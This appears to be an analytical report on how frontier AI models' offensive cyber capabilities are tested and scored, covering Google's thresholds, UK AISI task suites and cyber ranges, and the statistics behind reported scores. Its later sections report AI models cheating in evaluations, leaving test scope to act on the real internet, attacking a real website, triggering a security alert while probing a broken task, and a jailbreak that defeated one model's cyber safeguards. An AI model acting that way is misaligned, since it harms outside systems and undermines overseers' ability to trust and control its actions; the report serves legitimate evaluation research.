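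Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google called the results preliminary, but used them to confirm that the model was below the critical level. The strength of this evidence again depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails a task 200 times, its true success rate is very probably below 1.5%, but after ten failures it could still be as high as about 26%.

A score of zero also doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding, and a human attacker could perhaps complete a stage that it missed. Google's critical level concerns help to attackers, and Google says that partial automation of key skills counts as uplift. The end-to-end score therefore leaves out some of what Google set out to measure.

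Gemini 3 Pro scored near the top of an easy test and at the bottom of a difficult one. No test of intermediate difficulty showed how far it was from the critical level, so Google's experts had to judge that themselves. To help them interpret the scores, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, asking one or two specialists per case to estimate what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. This is a sensible way to connect a test score to real harm, but estimates from so few people are uncertain, and others might have set the threshold differently.

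In its account of the cyber tests, Google does not state what score triggers the alert. Gemini 2.5 models triggered it by solving six hard tasks, so the threshold was probably no higher than six, although Google revised its framework between the two generations.

### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, also crossed the cyber alert threshold but stayed below the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. By then the alert had applied to three generations of models in a row. It no longer distinguishes new models from earlier ones, so evaluators have to use the harder tests to tell whether a model is approaching the critical level.

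In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework in certain domains. These are lower than the critical levels and cover less severe risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses tracked levels for weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and for loss of control over AI. For cyber, it assesses only the critical level.

The cyber part fills seven pages, with sections on threat models, how Google tried to get the model's best performance, and independent testing. The part on weapons has a section about whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, but the cyber part has no separate section on this. The question is just as important there, because Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro based on tasks the model failed.

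### What each company discloses

The companies' two most detailed accounts are Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview and Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro. They leave out different things.

| Question | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| How many private challenges? | Not given (58 CTFs in mid-2025) | 50, plus 13 harder ones |
| Who wrote them? | Not given | Google and an unnamed third party |
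| What do they test? | CTF skills, without a breakdown | Four skills, and whole attacks |
| How did the model do? | Nearly all saturated | 11 of 12 hard tasks; 0 of 13 new ones |
| How many attempts per task? | Given for Cybench, CyberGym and Firefox | Between 10 and 200 |
| Any doubts about the scoring? | Grading errors on Cybench; two flaws dominate the Firefox test | Two unintended shortcuts |
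| What score triggers safeguards? | No formal threshold | An alert threshold, without its score |
| Which tests could outsiders rerun? | Cybench and CyberGym | None |

Google reveals more about its private tasks, including how many there are, why it chose those skills, and how the scores changed from one generation to the next. But after dropping its older tests, Google had no public benchmark left in its cyber assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, so outsiders could not check any of the scores. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives one number for the 13 tasks that supported the verdict, and Google writes there that it hopes to provide more details later, although Google DeepMind's website states that the full results of its evaluations are in its safety reports.

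Anthropic reveals less about its private tasks but gives outsiders more material for running their own tests. Anyone with access to Mythos Preview could rerun Cybench and CyberGym, and could use Mozilla's fixes to build a test similar to the Firefox one. Few people had that access, because Anthropic had restricted the model over the abilities that the tests measured.

Google could improve matters by publishing the 12 hard tasks, and would lose little because its models now solve almost all of them, but it may not have the right to publish them. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google writes that it developed the 50 challenges with a third party, while Rodriguez and colleagues write that the challenges came from Pattern Labs' own library. If Pattern Labs owns the tasks and still uses them to test other companies' models, it has good reason to keep them private.

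## The UK AI Security Institute's private tasks and cyber ranges

AISI's tests cover much of the middle ground that Google's two sets leave out. They range from beginner exercises to attacks on whole company networks, and AISI gives the same tasks to models from different developers. AISI says it began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to CTFs and later to ranges as the models improved.

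### Ninety-five narrow tasks

AISI calls its CTF-style tasks "narrow" because each tests a few skills in a self-contained setup. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI has 95 of these tasks, covering reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting flaws. AISI sorts them into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, apprentice level means less than a year of experience and expert level typically means more than ten. AISI says in the report that it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. In 2024, it had instead cited the risk of manipulation.

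AISI also measures difficulty by the time a human expert would need for each task. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. For the rest, it used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. The two scales can disagree because a tedious task can take a long time without requiring much experience, and an expert may spot the trick to a very hard one within minutes.

No model could complete an expert-tier task before April 2025. A year later, two models were passing about 70% of the time. Digital Watch gives AISI's results for four models without error bars, but it is possible to estimate them. In April, AISI gave each model about five attempts at each practitioner and expert task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All four pass rates match a whole number of successes out of 105, which is what 21 tasks with five attempts each would produce. If that is the right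 count, the standard error of a pass rate p lies between

√(p(1 − p) / 105) and √(p(1 − p) / 21)

The smaller value applies if all the tasks are equally hard for the model, so each of the 105 attempts is separate evidence. The larger value applies if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, because repeating an attempt then adds no information.

| Model | Expert-tier pass rate | Implied successes out of 105 | Estimated standard error, in points |
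|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 | 4.4 to 9.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 | 4.5 to 10.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 | 4.9 to 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 | 4.9 to 10.9 |

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is three attempts, far too few to say which model is better. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is 20 attempts, and that difference is probably real because both models faced the same tasks.

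Mythos Preview's scores show that a difference of a few points is weak evidence for ranking models. AISI first reported 73% in April, but the later comparison with GPT-5.5 has Mythos Preview at 68.6%, behind GPT-5.5's 71.4%. Using the April figure instead would put Mythos Preview ahead.

### From pass rates to a time horizon

AISI condenses the pass rates into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a chosen probability. The length is the time a human expert would need, however long the model takes. AISI describes the calculation in words, and its trends report credits the method to METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI models can do on their own. METR's method fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form,

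p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the expert's time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the length at which that chance is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most likely.

The horizon depends heavily on the success level. Setting p(t) to 80% in the formula gives

h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

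so with β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. AISI now concentrates on the 80% level. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If β were 1 for that model, it would succeed half the time on tasks of 64 minutes and a fifth of the time on tasks of a little over four hours. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite.

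AISI estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by resampling its data 1,000 times. Each round draws tasks at random from the suite, so some repeat and others are left out, then draws attempts within those tasks and recalculates the horizon. The error band is wide if leaving out a few tasks changes the horizon a lot.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

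H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m / D)

Here m is the number of months since the start, H₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time. AISI estimated D at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year with the first estimate and 5.9-fold with the second.

AISI describes the change as an acceleration, which is probably right, but the two estimates were measured differently. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the trends report covers growth since early 2023. The trends report also calls eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may already have been shorter. It relied on experts' estimates of task length, whereas AISI later had timings for more than a third of the tasks.

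Errors in those estimates distort the doubling time only if the proportional error changes with the length of the task, for instance because people are worse at guessing how long a day's work will take than a half-hour job. If experts instead overestimated every task by a factor of two, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be but would still double at the same rate.

The February figure also stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. This gives AISI's figure some support because the tasks are different, but both estimates come from the same kind of curve and would share its faults.

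### How a suite saturates

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from the trend, and AISI could no longer measure them properly with the suite. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

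A model's failures on long tasks show roughly where its logistic curve bends down. If the model passes every task, the curve could bend down just beyond the longest one or very far beyond it.

Suppose that each of the six tasks takes an expert ten hours, that a model gets five attempts at each, and that β = 1. The chance of a perfect record then depends on the model's true horizon as follows.

| True 80% horizon | Chance of passing one ten-hour attempt | Chance of passing all 30 |
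|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 90.9% | 6% |
| 250 hours | 99.0% | 74% |
| 2,500 hours | 99.9% | 97% |

Thirty passes are fairly good evidence against a horizon of 25 hours. But horizons of 250 hours (about six weeks of an expert's working time) and 2,500 hours (more than a year) would both usually produce a perfect record. The longer the assumed horizon, the better it fits a perfect record, so no finite horizon fits best. In practice β is also unknown, which makes the horizon even harder to estimate. AISI says its tasks aren't long enough to determine how sharply the two models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

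This is why the error bands for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reach so far upwards. The bands stay finite because the limit of 2.5 million tokens and AISI's simple scaffold cause some failures. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. At the top of GPT-5.5's curve, the failures come from a single task that the model always solves when it has more tokens.

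The suite saturated much sooner than its trend implied. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about five and a half doublings, or 26 months at 4.7 months each. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so on that trend models should not have passed all the longest tasks until late 2027. Mythos Preview was passing them all by May 2026. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the best models of its time, but that would explain only a few months of the difference.

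Mythos Preview could pass all six of the longest tasks, yet it failed about three in ten attempts at expert-tier tasks, where it had 20 times as many tokens. AISI's May figures include a newer version of the model, which may explain part of this discrepancy. The expert tier may also contain tasks that are short for a person but hard for a model, a mismatch that AISI acknowledges in general terms. Testers could still use the expert tier to distinguish between models in the spring of 2026, after the time horizon had stopped being useful for this. Whether a test suite is saturated therefore depends on the measure used as well as on the tasks.

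Adding longer tasks would extend the curve, but timing people on them takes a lot of expert time. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and timing three experts on a 40-hour task would take three working weeks in total. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a task twice as long as the present maximum would keep the curve usable for less than five more months. Short tasks remain useful for placing weaker models. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, which applies METR's method to other hacking tasks, combines five datasets that range from terminal commands that take a person less than a minute to challenges that take several hours. Fitting a curve to both old and new models requires this wide spread of lengths.

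### The Last Ones

AISI's ranges take longer than its narrow tasks, but AISI left them out of the time horizon because it had only two at the time. The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, would take an expert 14 or 20 hours by AISI's two estimates, not much longer than the 12-hour narrow task. Yet it was far harder for the models, even with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit on the narrow tasks.

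Runs this long overflow a model's memory. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes a standard scaffold with hacking tools that condenses the earlier part of a run when needed so that the model can continue. Each time, this may lose details, such as a password found 20 steps earlier, which the model would then have to find again.

AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's seven incomplete attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average, so most of the difference between the two models came from the three complete runs.

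All the models AISI ran with larger budgets kept making progress as they used more tokens, and AISI expects they would have continued to improve beyond 100 million tokens. Recent models gain the most from a larger budget, so a fixed limit understates their lead over older ones.

### Cooling Tower and the newer checkpoint

In April, Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office-computer part of the network and did not reach the industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the result therefore showed little about the model's ability to attack such equipment.

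Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a version saved during development) of the same model. AISI published the new results in May.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

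Digital Watch gives GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 2 of 10. AISI's own later post gives it as 3, which is probably the better figure.

With only ten attempts per model, the newer checkpoint would do at least this much better on The Last Ones about 18% of the time even if the two checkpoints were equally good. But it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so it probably was stronger.

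A modest improvement per step is enough to explain the jump. Suppose a model gets through each of the 32 steps independently with the same probability q, so that it completes the range with probability q³². A completion rate of 30% requires q to be 96.3%, and a rate of 60% requires 98.4%, so cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the completion rate. Real attacks are less regular, since some steps are much harder than others and a model can retry a failed step. The calculation still shows why the completion rate on a long range can stay at zero through several generations of models and then rise very fast.

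The checkpoint results also affect how far a reader can rely on a pre-release test, because a score applies only to the version tested. If the developer keeps training the model, customers may get a version that is better at hacking than the one AISI tested, under the same name. AISI concluded from these results that a notable jump in ability can happen without a new model release.

### Zero Energy

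AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it planned harder ones. In December it reported on the hardest so far, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed its security design. The range took five months to design, build and secure.

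The network has three separately managed parts, for the company's offices, its system administrators and its researchers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the defences. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the individual computers. A model starts on its own machine, which is connected to the network, but it has no login for the network. AISI gave the models only a goal, which was to gain control of the Windows computers in the research part by recovering the scrambled password of the main administrator account.

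AISI planted no weaknesses in Zero Energy, unlike in The Last Ones, where it had planted a chain of them for the model to find. It wanted to know whether models could find a way through a network whose designers had tried to leave no way in.

Without a planted route, the test is more realistic, but a model's failure is harder to interpret because the builders can't be sure that a solution exists. If every model had failed, the models might have been too weak or the network might have had no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are informative only because two other models succeeded.

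| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solved runs | No solved runs |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

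Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took about three times as long. Thesis9 objects to news stories that compare the five hours with the five months spent building the range, because designing a network and breaking into it are different jobs. A comparison with a team of human attackers on the same range would be more useful.

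AISI says that both Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This took knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. That may partly be because original research wasn't needed there, since a model could follow a planted route with known techniques.

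Zero Energy saturated as a pass/fail test the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%, and 11 in 11 with any above 76%, so the results don't establish which Astra model is more reliable. The newer model was, however, nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Time and cost will remain useful for comparing models for a while after every model passes, though they also depend on the developer's prices and computers.

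### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what a member of the public could do with either model. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access.

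The results also show what would be at stake if the safeguards failed, as GPT-5.5's did when AISI tested them in the spring. AISI's experts found a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, Digital Watch reports. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. These findings are not evidence about Astra's safeguards, which are newer.

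Security software ran automatically on the network's computers, but no person or AI responded to its warnings, so the test can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access once noticed, or do real damage to a live network. The median run took 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a good deal of time to react. Many companies have no such team, so the lack of defenders in the test matters less for them.

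The effect of the fault in the range itself is harder to judge. AISI had meant the models to start outside the network and break into an exposed machine first. According to its technical report, quoted by Zorz, a misconfigured router let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services without taking over an exposed machine. It still had no login, but AISI says it effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold.

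This removes a stage, possibly a difficult one, from the attack that AISI designed. The result is still strong evidence about what the models can do from inside a hardened network. Skipping the stage makes the comparison with The Last Ones a little fairer, since models also start that range with a foothold. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much.

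In a range with no planted route, any way in comes from a weakness the builders overlooked, such as the router fault. Real networks contain such mistakes too. A network with better routing might have taken longer to breach, but the same is true of many real companies' networks if they had no errors.

AISI also mentions several smaller conditions, some of which made the attack easier and some harder. The right-hand column gives only the estimated direction of each effect.

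| Condition | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|
| A set of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, was off because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines | Easier |
| The computers had only the updates available before September 2026 | Easier |
| The goal was narrow: one administrator's scrambled password | No evidence on stealing data or disrupting a company |
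| The network was small and had no cloud services | Mixed: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| There were no real users and no clutter of old systems | Probably harder: nobody to trick and no forgotten machines |
| The models had no internet access | Harder, though it also stopped them from looking up answers |
| AISI did not use the best possible scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance | Harder |

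The lack of cloud services is the biggest limit on applying the result elsewhere. Most organisations now rely on cloud companies to check logins and run part of their security, and AISI calls a network with no such services unusual. An attack that works on Zero Energy may have no equivalent in an organisation that uses cloud services, which will have weaknesses of its own.

AISI wants readers to treat the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. That is reasonable for ability in general, especially since AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The results are less clearly a lower bound on success against a real company, because the disabled protections, the old updates and the router fault all made this network easier to break. AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models.

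In the next version of the range, AISI will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If a model succeeds from the inside but not from the outside, the outer defences are still keeping it out, which the first version could not show. AISI also expects to test models from other developers. Until it does, readers can use Zero Energy to compare OpenAI's models with one another but not with Anthropic's or Google's.

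## From a model's run to a reported score

GPT-5.5's pass rate of 71.4% on AISI's expert-tier tasks in April 2026 is probably based on 105 attempts, five at each of 21 tasks. Every attempt leaves a transcript of the model's reasoning, its commands and their output. AISI made a series of decisions to turn those transcripts into a percentage, and other reasonable decisions would have produced a different number.

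### From 105 attempts to one percentage

Before an attempt starts, AISI normally disables the developer's cyber filters to measure the model's ability without them. GPT-5.5's results on ExploitGym with and without OpenAI's filters showed that this choice can matter more than any other. AISI also chooses the scaffold and the token budget.

Each success or failure moves the final score by a little under one percentage point. But some attempts end for reasons unrelated to hacking skill, such as a server crash or the model refusing to continue. The tester can repeat such an attempt, drop it, or count it as a failure, and can drop a whole task that turns out to be faulty.

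The table applies different rules to the same 75 successes in 105 attempts.

| Reporting rule | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts (pass@1) | 71.4% |
| Average without one task that the model never solved | 75.0% |
| Average without one task that it always solved | 70.0% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 71.4% to 100% |
| Share of tasks solved all five times | 0% to 71.4% |

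The last two rows are ranges because the published average doesn't show how the successes were spread across the tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had about 72 successes on the same set. If AISI dropped a single task that GPT-5.5 always solved and Mythos Preview never did, GPT-5.5 would score 70% and Mythos Preview 72%, reversing their order.

Nothing suggests that AISI chose its tasks to favour a model, and testers often have good reasons for leaving tasks out. Anthropic, for example, omitted five Cybench tasks because of infrastructure limits. Cybench is public, so anyone can see the full set, but readers can't tell if a tester drops tasks from a private suite without mentioning it.

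### The token budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports how larger budgets affected results when AISI and Irregular each tested them on their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Its example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at about 5.4 points each. A tester who stopped this model at 25 million tokens would report about 25%.

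On a long task, the token budget can determine whether a model scores zero. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed, and a reader who saw only the zeros might have concluded that none of them could complete the task.

The token budget also changes AISI's estimates of progress. AISI estimates that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's releases, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 14-hour figure calls for caution because, when AISI described the suite in May, its longest task took an expert 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate extends the fitted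 curve beyond the data.

A single attempt is fairly cheap. With the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of its 95 narrow tasks would cost about $4,750 per model. Testing each model at several token budgets, with enough repeats for precise results, costs more.

METR (2026) argues in a note on metrics that a raw score is good enough if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the metric needs to take spending into account. Irregular proposed one such metric, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts at $10 each has a cost per success of $50. This figure tends to fall as the budget rises, then climb again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

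### One attempt or ten

A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts scores 20% by pass@1. If the attempts are independent, its pass@10 is

1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 ≈ 89%

The first number makes the model look as if it usually fails, and the second as if it usually succeeds.

Converting a single-attempt success rate to pass@10 works for one task but not for a suite's average. As with OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench, the suite's pass@10 depends on how the successes are spread across tasks, so an average success rate of 20% could mean a pass@10 anywhere from 20% to about 89%.

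Even with one task, the tester has to choose a formula. Suppose that two of ten attempts succeeded and the tester wants to estimate pass@5. Putting the observed 20% into the usual formula gives 67%. The alternative is to consider every possible group of five among the ten attempts and work out what share of the groups includes a success:

1 − C(8,5) / C(10,5) = 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The second method is better because the first gives an answer that is too low on average. A reader who doesn't know which method the tester used can't compare the result with another tester's.

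Pass@10 is a suitable measure for an attacker working on a private copy of a program, who can fail nine times at no risk. On a live network, the first failure may alert the defenders.

### Twelve successes in twelve runs

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate on the range is p, the chance of 12 successes is p^12. A two-sided 95% interval rules out rates so low that this chance would be less than 2.5%, so its lower end is

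p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 74%

The 12 runs therefore put the true rate above about 74%. A one-sided 95% limit, which places the whole 5% chance of error at the lower end, gives 78%.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault interrupted a twelfth. AISI left out the interrupted run, which puts the lower end of the two-sided interval at 72%. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the lower end to 62%. Leaving it out is right if the fault had nothing to do with the model, but readers have to rely on AISI's judgement about that.

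Every run used the same network, with the same router fault, so these percentages don't apply to other networks. AISI has a sample of one for estimating how often the model could break into hardened networks in general. By the same formula, one success in one trial is compatible with any rate above 2.5%. More runs on Zero Energy would narrow the first interval but not this one.

The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which advises that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That advice is sensible given how quickly models have improved across many tests, but the 12 runs alone could not support it.

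### Models that break the rules

A correct flag doesn't prove that the model followed the rules. On 21 July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models try to break the rules in its cyber tasks. It defines cheating as trying to reach the goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive, and AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

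AISI had a language model read each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and mark any violations. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how often it missed violations by testing it on ones that people had already found. AISI treats the violation rates as lower bounds because the monitor probably missed some violations.

All five models tried to break the rules in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs for each model, which matches five attempts at each of AISI's 95 narrow tasks. The Decoder reports the count for GPT-5.4, and the other counts in the table follow from the percentages.

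| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat, out of 475 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the three OpenAI models are too close together to rank. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the way developers train their models matters more.

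These rates include cheating attempts that didn't work, so they don't measure how far cheating inflated AISI's scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has gone unnoticed in those results.

Once a tester finds a violation, it has to decide how to score the run. A model might find 50 correct flags in 100 attempts, ten of them by breaking the rules. Its score is 50% if the tester counts all the flags, 40% if the tester counts the ten as failures, and 44% (40 out of 90) if the tester excludes those runs. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without breaking the rules. A model can also lower its own score by cheating if it uses up its token budget on a forbidden route that fails.

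One cyber task was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The model under test kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually set off a security alert at AISI. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

An impossible task can't measure ability, because a model can pass it only by cheating. One such task among 95 would limit a perfect, honest model to 98.9%, which hardly matters. But if it were one of the six longest tasks, on which AISI's estimates for the best models depend, that model could score at most 83% on those six. A model that gave up would score zero whether the task was impossible or merely hard.

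An impossible task can still measure whether a model stays within the rules. Anthropic has since added one to its pre-release tests for that purpose.

### Open networks in the summer of 2026

A week after the cheating study, AISI stopped a cyber test because models had acted outside it on the real internet. The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs of seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In ten runs, a model acted beyond the test's scope. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

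AISI found problems with this test beyond those ten runs. In a number of runs, the instructions were wrong and led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. Runs with wrong instructions test something different from runs with correct ones, so an average of the two is hard to interpret. The wrong instructions don't fully explain why models left the scope, since some did so even when they had what they needed.

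The runs also affected one another. AISI reports that one agent left material online that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused something another developer's model had left in public. The formulas for pass@k and for confidence intervals assume that attempts are independent, but some later attempts had help from earlier ones. This help could raise the later scores, and the 122 runs provide less evidence than 122 independent runs would.

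AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. This was standard in its cyber tests at the time, but Anthropic notes that it no longer is. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

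Scores from before the new network rules reflect a model and whatever it could find online, while later scores reflect a model and the tools AISI provides. If a model tested in November scores lower than one tested in June, the rules may be part of the reason. AISI could estimate their effect by retesting an older model under the new rules.

Irregular had the opposite kind of failure. It meant to isolate its tests from the internet and told the models they had no access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. OpenAI learned of this on 29 July. In one test, the target's made-up name happened to match a real website, and the model attacked that website instead.

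Anthropic found four similar incidents in tests that a single outside partner had built. The partner was probably Irregular, which told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers in the same environment. The earliest of Anthropic's four dates from January 2026, about six months before Anthropic disclosed the first three. All four happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model.

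A tester who believed these tests were offline would have reported them as offline in good faith. The open connection could have inflated a score if a model found useful material online, or lowered it if the model spent its time on a real system that didn't contain the flag. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a model could waste a lot of effort this way. OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the Irregular tests whether any published score needed correcting.

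### Checking how the model got the flag

A tester can read the transcript to find out whether a model earned a flag. The August 2026 trace-level study by Milner and colleagues automates this for public CTF tasks. Their system orders a run's actions and labels each one by its stage in an attack. It then identifies where the flag first appeared and whether the model had carried out a real attack on the target before then. Two language models from different developers judged every run separately, to guard against a judge favouring a model from its own family.

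The six tested models recovered 1,056 flags. Milner and colleagues sorted these flags using the Claude model's judgements, and people settled the cases in which a flag appeared only in the model's reasoning. The results were as follows.

| How the model got the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| After an attack that the transcript shows | 72.9% |
| By working it out, which human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
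| With neither kind of evidence | 16.2% |

In most of the last group, 151 cases, the flag was exposed, so the model came across it without having to attack anything. In another 17, the model remembered the answer or looked it up. A private task with an exposed flag will overstate every model's ability until the tester notices.

When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for flags that followed a visible attack, the models' scores fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the models recovered flags in about three quarters of attempts and 27% of those flags lacked a visible attack, which implies an average drop of about 20 points. The rule is too strict for some tasks, since a model that correctly works out an encrypted message in its reasoning should get credit for the flag. Crediting those cases would reduce the average drop to about 12 points.

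The stricter rule also changed the order of the models. The rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.60 across all tasks, 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only six models, a small change in one score can change these correlations a lot, but they are reason enough to distrust a ranking based on narrow leads.

In two of the runs that Milner and colleagues describe in detail, the test environment was broken. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed, wrote that the challenge was well known, and produced the correct flag anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target and found a published solution instead. Faulty tasks would normally lower a score, but in these runs they led to unearned successes.

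Security researchers checked a sample of 92 automated judgements without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its findings that a model had carried out a genuine attack and 86.7% of its findings that an attack was missing. Some of the flags in the second group may therefore be legitimate.

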